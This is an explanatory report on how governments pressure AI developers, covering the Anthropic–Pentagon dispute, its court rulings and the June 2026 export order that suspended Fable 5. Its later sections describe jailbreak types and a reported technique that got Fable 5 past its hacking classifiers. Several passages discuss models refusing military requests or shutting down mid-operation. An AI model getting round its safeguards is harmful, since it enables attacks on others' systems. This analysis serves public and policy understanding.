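The supply-chain statutes let officials exclude a supplier but not force it to supply anything. Much of the pressure on the supplier comes through contractors, which must keep the excluded product out of the work the order covers and may drop it everywhere to be safe. The courts allowed a narrow exclusion of Anthropic and rejected a broader one. Exclusion is a poor way to obtain a model, since it cuts the government off from the model it wanted. It works better as a punishment or a warning to other suppliers.

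Export controls let the government stop a company from sharing technology. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends a controlled item abroad, and it treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. It can also tell a single company by letter that a particular item needs a licence, without first publishing a general rule. An AI developer could therefore lose its foreign customers and have to keep some engineers who are foreign nationals away from the model. In June 2026 an export-control directive led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

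Export rules cannot force a company to build a model or remove a safeguard, but officials can ask for something in return for a licence. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China as part of an arrangement for export licences. A government could bargain with an AI developer over its usage policy in the same way, and the developer might find it hard to show a court that the government had compelled it.

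The government has limited power to classify private research. Under the executive order that governs most classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, which normally excludes research that a company funds itself. The main exceptions are nuclear weapons information, which can be secret no matter who discovers it, and inventions in patent applications, on which the government can impose secrecy orders. AI developers can avoid patent secrecy orders by not applying for patents.

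A company is more likely to come under secrecy rules by accepting classified work. Its staff then need security clearances and cannot discuss some of what they do, even with colleagues. A contract that the developer signed freely can therefore make outside testing harder, because the government can keep secret any tests of a model's classified version, even if it has no power over the company's other research.

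### Control without ownership

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, in *Soft Nationalization* (2024), predict that the US government will control AI developers by combining powers like these. They expect officials to add controls a few at a time as their national-security concerns grow, and to consider full nationalization only as a last resort. Unlike some forecasters, they think a single government project modelled on the Manhattan Project is unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons. It would have to bring under one organisation an industry that already involves enormous private investment and tens of thousands of people, and whose products are spreading through the economy.

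Such controls could include security rules, limits on who may work on a model, government oversight of a company's decisions, and military contracts. Title III of the DPA could fund a less coercive version, since it lets the president offer loans, subsidies and commitments to buy. The bill to renew the Act would set rules for using it to buy shares in companies. A company subject to all of these measures might have few important decisions left to make, even though no single one amounts to nationalization.

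The events of 2026 fit this account fairly well. The government used contract terms, an exclusion, an export-control directive and a request for early access to new models, and it left the developers privately owned. Cheng and Katzke's account of officials' motives fits less well, because Judge Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

Gradual control would leave several companies building frontier models, which avoids the added coup risk of a single project. Customers, courts and employees could also object at each step. But a single project would need a lot of money from Congress, which would have to debate it openly, whereas officials can impose many smaller controls under existing laws, with no single vote on whether the state should direct AI development. People who watch only for a seizure might miss the point at which a developer lost the ability to refuse.

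This also makes the test of remedy more important. A government would have to close a wartime project or publicly decide to keep it, but separate controls can remain in force because nobody acts to remove them.

### What a government would get by taking over a developer

Even if the law let a government nationalize an AI developer, it might not have a frontier model for long. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, assumes that a sufficiently motivated state can change the rules, and considers what would happen next. jhallard, who did technical work at a frontier developer for several years, compares such companies to steel mills because both use vast amounts of energy and equipment to turn raw inputs into something valuable. But steelmakers have a reliable recipe, while AI researchers often cannot explain why one training run did well and another disappointed.

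Much of a developer's knowledge is therefore tacit, held in people's experience and in how they work together rather than in documents. Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for tens of millions of dollars each and, according to jhallard, still could not rejoin the leading developers. A government that seized a company's offices would get the documents and computers but would still need the staff's cooperation. California's employment law lets researchers move to a competitor whenever they like, and many of the most valuable ones are rich enough not to need the job.

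The essay follows an imaginary dispute that begins like the real one:

1. The government forces Anthropic to supply an existing model without contractual limits. Within three months, other companies have better ones.
2. It then gets access to the newest model, but the model itself refuses some military and surveillance requests because of its training.
3. The government compels Anthropic to retrain the model. The company delivers it, but takes twice as long as usual because staff have lost their enthusiasm.
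4. Several senior people leave, probably starting with those who work on making models behave as intended. Investors become nervous, and the company struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered.
5. The government rescues the company in return for board seats and more classified work. By then the company has slowed down so much that it is no longer at the frontier.

In the second step, a modest demand can lead to a severe one. If officials remove a contractual limit and the model still refuses, the only way left to get what they want is to have someone retrain it.

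jhallard presents the scenario as a thought experiment, and it depends on employees resenting the government. In a war, they might support the government and work harder. They would also have less reason to leave if the government made the same demands of every developer. A state that cannot win over a reluctant company's staff can redirect resources to a willing competitor. jhallard estimates that redirecting new chips could take months or years, but that another developer might be able to use a seized data centre within weeks.

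Falling behind the frontier also matters less for some purposes than for others. According to jhallard, armed forces often care more about reliability than about the newest system, but would want the best available model for cyber operations and strategic planning. A government that wanted to search its citizens' messages might be satisfied with last year's model, in which case the practical limits would offer little protection against the use that Anthropic refused to allow.

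These limits may also shrink. Developers already use their models to write the software for building the next ones, and jhallard considers this the most important process keeping a company ahead. If AI takes over more of the research, a government that seized the best model would need fewer willing researchers to improve it.

Trying to take over a developer is risky as well as difficult. In jhallard's scenario, the people who know most about why a model might misbehave are the most likely to leave first. The government could lose its lead and still end up with a badly tested model in an important role. A leader who understood this would have a reason to bargain with a developer rather than coerce it, but a leader in a hurry might coerce it anyway.

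### Compulsion in China

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and lets intelligence agencies ask them for necessary help. Because the duty concerns intelligence work, it would more naturally cover a demand for a user's messages than an order to retrain a model. Foreign commentators often overstate the law's reach by taking it as proof that Beijing can make any Chinese company do anything.

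The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 is a closer equivalent of the DPA. It lets the state requisition civilian resources after formally ordering a mobilisation. But the wording of either law is a poor guide to the real limits on the state. Chinese officials may rarely need to cite a law, and a developer that thought an order unlawful could not expect an independent court to block it, as Anthropic could in the United States.

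Reports about DeepSeek, the company that developed the R1 model, suggest how such pressure can work. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. The company reportedly tried to train its next model on the Ascend chips, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia's for training, while still trying to run the model on Huawei's. The attempt contributed to a delay in the model's release.

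The evidence for this is moderate. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and the many articles that repeated its story do not independently confirm it. DeepSeek announced that month that it had designed a number format in its V3.1 model for forthcoming Chinese chips, which makes the technical part of the story more plausible. But a company worried about losing access to Nvidia's chips could have done the same without official encouragement. The newspaper also described encouragement rather than an order, and outsiders cannot tell what would have happened if DeepSeek had declined.

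If the report is right, government pressure slowed down DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers. Officials apparently accepted a delay to depend less on American chips, so the pressure came from the rivalry with the United States even though it did not speed up the race. The report gives no indication that they wanted DeepSeek to remove a safeguard.

The evidence for travel restrictions is slightly better, because two news organisations reported them separately. In late February 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. In March *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that the company's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. It is also uncertain how far the state was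 responsible in DeepSeek's case, since a company has its own reasons to keep competitors and foreign governments away from its engineers.

According to jhallard, American AI developers have some protection because their staff can move elsewhere. Travel restrictions would remove part of that protection. A researcher in Hangzhou who cannot leave the country can still resign or work less hard, but cannot take what they know to a laboratory abroad.

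## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest known case of a government pressing a developer to drop its limits. Outsiders can only guess how Chinese officials press a developer, but this dispute is much better documented because Anthropic sued and the government had to produce its emails and memos. Judge Rita Lin's order of 27 August 2026, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account and relies mostly on undisputed facts.

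### Two limits in a contract

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon had Claude Gov from March 2025. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August Anthropic agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

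Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial policy. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), weapons development. But it had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

These two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. It could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic had no access to the scores. If officials had broken the contract, Anthropic might never have found out. The company also could not change a model or shut it down once the Pentagon had deployed it. The limits therefore affected only officials who meant to keep to the contract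 or who feared the consequences if a breach were exposed.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 extended this demand to every AI supplier.

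Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei explained why in emails to Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, he argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

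NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If that is true, the two sides were arguing about who had the right to rule out those uses.

The Pentagon's best practical argument concerns how exceptions to the limits would work. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that officials who needed an exception would have to call the company in real time. Lin described this as an offer to allow exceptions, whereas Michael treated it as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. An officer with minutes to decide would have good reason to object to phoning a company first.

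### The ultimatum and the orders

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and told him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. According to Anthropic's account of the meeting, which the government did not dispute, he never suggested that Claude was insecure or open to tampering.

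Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He also forbade any company that did business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, while requiring Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

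Agencies began to comply that day. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, and the head of the housing finance regulator announced his agency would stop using it. Over the next week the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other agencies cut off access. Many of them had no part in the dispute over weapons and surveillance.

The formal justification came later, in a four-page memo by Michael dated 2 March that contains the government's entire rationale. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

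More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

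### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two statutes, and challenges to them go to different courts. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August she granted Anthropic summary judgment on nearly all of its claims, which means she decided them without a trial because no important fact was in dispute.

For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have responded the same way without the speech, not merely that it could have.

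The evidence of motive was unusually direct. Michael had written that the risk from Anthropic increased when the company began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The orders came the day after Amodei's public refusal.

The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that officials acted only when it rejected their contract terms. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted restrictions on Claude for two years, while praising the company and giving it high security clearances. The government had also said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin took this as effectively admitting that accepting the terms would not have spared the company punishment. That inference is open to question,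 since officials might have trusted a company that had just given in. But that possibility does not explain why the government needed to ban Claude from agencies with no role in national security.

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no notice of the accusations and no chance to answer them. An answer might have changed the outcome, because Michael's main fear was mistaken. He had written that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, but a deployed Claude model does not change. To alter it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The government later stopped defending the claim that Anthropic had access to deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, one whose inner workings people cannot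 readily inspect.

The statute before Lin, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. She held that a supplier which openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary in this sense. Hegseth had also failed to give Congress the required explanation of why milder measures would not work. The government conceded that no law authorised his ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

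Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, so her ruling did not require it to buy Claude. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president's order violated the separation of powers.

### The appeals court's ruling

The second lawsuit concerned 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018. On 8 April, three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend Hegseth's designation under this law while the case continued. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

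The same D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation by two to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". FASCSA covers the risk that someone may manipulate a technology's design or operation in a way that affects how it works. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" meant something like sabotage or malicious code. The majority read it as "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, a developer that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating it, even if it does so openly and for good reasons. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant.

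The majority also thought the Pentagon's fears were reasonable. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The Pentagon had begun to doubt Claude after an Anthropic executive asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an overseas operation. According to RedState, Anthropic submitted press reports that identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. But Amodei told the Pentagon before the orders of 27 February that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation, and Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop it.

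In her dissent, which Formosa Deportiva quotes, Henderson wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers.

Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could probably call almost any leading developer a supply-chain risk, because these developers train their models to refuse some requests. It could then exclude the ones it disliked. Losing a customer would not matter much by itself, but the power to exclude also makes threats more credible. Officials negotiating a contract can now point to a court ruling that they may exclude a company for the limits it builds into its product.

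### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different orders under different laws, so the government can comply with both rulings.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Lin | Katsas and Rao; Henderson dissented |
| Measures under review | The president's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and the designation under § 3252 | The designation under § 4713 |
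| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive required | Yes | No |
| Free speech | Officials retaliated | Officials did not retaliate |
| Lack of advance notice | Unconstitutional | Harmless |
| Winner | Anthropic, on nearly all claims | The Pentagon |

The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the department. It can't stop those contractors from using Claude for other work, and other agencies may still use it. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case.

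The difference between "adversary" and "any person" explains why the courts disagreed about whether Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. It doesn't explain why they disagreed about retaliation, since Hegseth made both designations at the same time, after the same dispute. They may have disagreed about retaliation because the measures differed in scope. An official with no grudge against Anthropic might well have excluded Claude from military systems, but probably would not have banned a contractor from using it in unrelated commercial work.

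The views on notice are harder to reconcile. According to Anthropic's petition for a rehearing, the majority thought hearing from the company first would not have changed Hegseth's decision. But Lin thought Anthropic could easily have cleared up the mistake about how its technology works.

The courts also describe the limits differently. The majority noted Anthropic's own statement that it "encodes restrictions into Claude", whereas Lin found that the limits on Pentagon use were only in the contract. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But Lin's account of the evidence includes no case of Claude Gov refusing a military task because of either disputed limit. The majority was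 concerned about what Anthropic might build into a later model.

Katsas and Rao had raised a broader concern at the hearing in May. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Katsas described it as "unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This is a reasonable worry about using AI in war, but it applies to every supplier's models, so it can't explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and kept buying from its competitors.

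On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against "hostile foreign actors" into one that covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). In the latest known step, the government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The losing side could later ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, and the deadline would normally run from the D.C. Circuit's decision on rehearing.

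### What other developers accepted

Google was the first developer to supply GenAI.mil, followed by OpenAI and xAI. By the time of the ultimatum, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had also accepted them for classified work.

Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a new Pentagon deal that reportedly included a "safety layer". In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about the terms. He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a competitor and had just taken his customer. A technical safeguard can be stronger than a contractual one, because it can block a forbidden use that the developer would never have heard about. How strong this one is depends on what it blocks and who can change it, and the public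 knows too little about either to say whether OpenAI gave up more than Anthropic would have.

The Pentagon had other suppliers, so Anthropic's refusal could keep the military from using AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons only if every other capable developer refused too. If there were four capable developers, each with an independent 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse is about 41%. If the government publicly punished one and the other three became more cautious, lowering their chances to 60% each, the figure would fall to about 17%. These numbers are invented, and real companies watch each other, so one company's refusal could also encourage the rest. Still, a government with several suppliers might gain from publicly punishing one if this makes the others less likely to refuse, even if it never gets the punished company's model.

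Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacities, while their employers continued selling to the Pentagon. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. This is evidence that contractors were afraid, but it does not show that any AI developer dropped a safeguard as a result.

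Other models could not fully replace Claude, at least at first. Hegseth praised Claude's abilities and wanted up to six more months of service, and Michael kept negotiating after the designation. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it offered for defensive cybersecurity work. News outlets reported at the time that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. A better model therefore gave Anthropic some bargaining power even after the blacklisting, but not enough to keep its place in the Pentagon's systems. In early October the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

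### Retaliation, choice of supplier or competition

The Pentagon's defenders can describe the dispute as a buyer choosing its supplier. That description fits the exclusion upheld by the D.C. Circuit fairly well, and the government's lawyers made the designation under § 3252 sound similarly modest. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told Lin's court that the designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even to write software for a Pentagon national-security system. But this concession weakens the security argument, because officials who feared that Anthropic would sabotage its model would have had reason to keep Claude away from that software.

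Retaliation explains the orders of 27 February much better than a buyer's freedom to choose does. Amodei had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so it could have let the relationship end. Instead, the president banned Claude across the government and threatened Anthropic with prosecution if it was unhelpful during the transition, and Hegseth tried to cut the company off from every military contractor. Lin's ruling on these measures still stands.

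Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February was compulsion, whichever court is right about motive. He threatened to cut Anthropic off from other customers, or force it to supply the product, unless it accepted terms it thought unsafe.

Competition among suppliers made the government's threat stronger, and Hegseth mentioned the other suppliers at the meeting. Competition alone might have made a less determined company give in, but without the threat, Anthropic would have lost only its Pentagon business.

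### Whether the dispute was part of the race

The dispute is most informative for the test of cause. The reasons Lin quotes from Michael's memo concern who controls military operations and how Anthropic behaved in the negotiations and the press, not a rival's progress in AI. Her finding of retaliation clearly passes the test.

The D.C. Circuit's account may pass too. If the Pentagon excluded Claude because it feared the model would fail during an operation, the pressure came from military needs that exist without an AI race. However, the Pentagon official who mentioned China during the dispute may have been sincere. Competition with China could also explain why the department was in a hurry to use AI. The court record is better evidence of why officials punished Anthropic than of why they wanted an "any lawful use" clause.

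The case provides little evidence on the test of effect. Nobody made Anthropic retrain Claude, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon used it for either forbidden purpose. The main harm so far is that other developers may be more afraid to refuse, and competition for contracts can also lead developers to abandon their limits. Applying the test of remedy would require seeing what officials do after the race ends. Hegseth called his decision "final", but he said so in anger, and his department was still negotiating five days later.

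One case also cannot show how often governments compel AI developers. The public knows about this dispute because Anthropic refused publicly, sued, and had enough money to continue without the Pentagon. A developer that quietly dropped a safeguard after a phone call would leave no court record. Anthropic had also already quarrelled with the Trump administration over issues including AI regulation and chip exports, and Amodei believed that the company was being punished partly for not supporting Trump. Another president, or a developer with better political connections, might have settled the same contract dispute without any public orders.

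Finally, Hegseth could do without Claude because he had other suppliers. If only one developer had a model that the military badly needed, blacklisting that developer would hurt the Pentagon as well. Officials would then have more reason to compromise, but also more reason to order the developer to supply the model, which Hegseth threatened to do but never did.

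## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic for keeping limits on its models. In June the Commerce Department acted against the company because officials thought the limits on one model were too easy to get around. People who fear state compulsion mostly worry that governments will remove safeguards. The June case is useful for testing that worry because the government demanded a stronger safeguard.

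### One model with two sets of limits

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that the company at first supplied it only to selected partners. On 9 June Anthropic released two models that share one underlying system. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as the strongest the company had applied.

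Those safeguards include classifiers, which are filters against hacking. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless. A user who gets only slightly past them, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak, should therefore reach only material from this safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do one specific dangerous thing, and a universal jailbreak gets it to do a whole class of them.

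Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had warned that someone would probably find one eventually, because no developer yet knows how to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

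### From a phone call to a shutdown

Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) recounts that on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to say that users could jailbreak Anthropic's newest models. Amazon's researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to do some security work that its classifiers should have blocked. On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes and, according to a source familiar with Anthropic, had received no earlier warning.

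Anthropic received the formal order at 5:21 that afternoon, Washington time. The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the replies stopped at 9:59 p.m. He reported this in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a blog post that takes its title from the company's announcement.

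The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter arrived. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to the company who denies any refusal and says that officials gave no details in their first call. Both accounts could be partly true. A company may think it is cooperating when it asks for evidence before withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people, but an official with a 90-minute deadline may take the request as a refusal.

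### How a rule about nationality cut off everyone

Lutnick's letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans. But export controls also apply to foreigners inside the United States, so the letter covered a Canadian engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Paris. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed to check every user's nationality. It had no reliable way to do this in real time, and the order took effect immediately.

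Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a foreign employee might use a restricted model through a sales tool or a coding program that sends it requests automatically. Anthropic faced penalties for any mistake, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff, so it may have excluded some of the engineers best able to repair the safeguards.

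The order was a poor way to keep the models from hostile armies. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic was already voluntarily blocking users in adversary countries, so the people who newly lost access were mostly in allied countries or the United States. The order makes more sense as a substitute for a recall. Officials had asked Anthropic to take the model down, but Congress had given them no general power to recall an AI model. An immediate ban on all foreigners had nearly the same result. No public evidence shows whether Lutnick expected that result when he signed the letter.

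### What officials feared and what the tests found

In the letter, Lutnick cited a general risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no evidence that these two models posed that risk. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Officials raised the jailbreak only by phone and later in public comments, and Anthropic had to work out for itself which report had alarmed them.

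The jailbreak also explains only the order's restriction on Fable 5. Someone who gets past Fable 5's classifiers might gain abilities close to those of Mythos 5. But the partners who used Mythos 5 already had a version with fewer safeguards, and a flaw in Fable 5 did not change who had access to Mythos 5.

The most important disagreement is about how much the jailbreak unlocked. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the more powerful model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up a few minor, known weaknesses. It then gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones found the same weaknesses. In the one case where Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness, every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5.

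If this is right, taking Fable 5 offline did almost nothing to hinder attackers, because they could have used a different model. The comparison is good evidence because anyone with Amazon's report can repeat it, but Anthropic ran the tests and had much to gain from the result. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter on 14 June, just two days after the order and before Anthropic, Amazon and the government had finished reviewing the evidence.

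Anthropic changed the safeguards, although it considered the flaw minor. Working with the government, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. But if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. That many attempts would also give Anthropic more chances to detect the attacker. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

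According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it counts against the order, because the department's own experts thought well of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. But this is Anthropic's account. Lutnick's public statement was that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (quoted in Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

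The department withdrew the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let the trusted organisations on a list use Mythos 5, and let their foreign employees and Anthropic's use it too. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

### The voluntary scheme of 2 June

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed a much milder executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed the head of the National Security Agency to use classified tests to decide which models had advanced enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". It also gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Developers that joined could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners,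 and could work with officials to choose those partners.

The directive went further than the executive order in almost every respect. It was binding, applied to a single company, and came three days after the public release, before the agencies had finished the voluntary framework. It also dealt with ordinary customers, whereas the executive order covers only the period before a wider launch.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of the executive order because of the order's promise about licensing. That promise only rules out reading the section on frontier models as authority for a mandatory licence, and another clause preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws. Lutnick relied on export law, so he probably did not breach the order, but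 he undermined what companies could reasonably have expected from it. Anthropic says that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5 for release. If so, a developer cooperated with the government's review and still lost its model within the week.

Lawyers also doubt that export law extends this far. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown points out that three advisory opinions on the department's website treat remote use of cloud software as not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. The rule on military intelligence also concerns particular countries, and nobody had used it to restrict access worldwide. Mayer Brown accepts, though, that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for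 their fear.

No court settled the question, so the department could try the same legal theory again. Legion, a legal software company with developers in Canada, sued over the order but dropped the case in July, after the government had withdrawn the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Anthropic did not join the case.

### Protection or arbitrary power

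A defender of the order can point out that, by 12 June, a large technology company had warned officials about a model whose maker had called a closely related one too dangerous to release widely. Officials could let a suspended model back online later, but they could not undo a cyberattack on a bank or a power grid. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to call the flaw minor, since it had just launched its leading product and had filed confidentially to go public. The government acted about a day after Jassy's call.

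The order probably also led to a stricter classifier than Anthropic would have chosen on its own. The company thought the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, so it might otherwise have left the classifier alone or fixed it more slowly. The evidence that the order made anyone safer is weaker. For two weeks Anthropic's partners could not use Mythos 5 to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, and programmers who use Fable 5 for legitimate security work now get more refusals.

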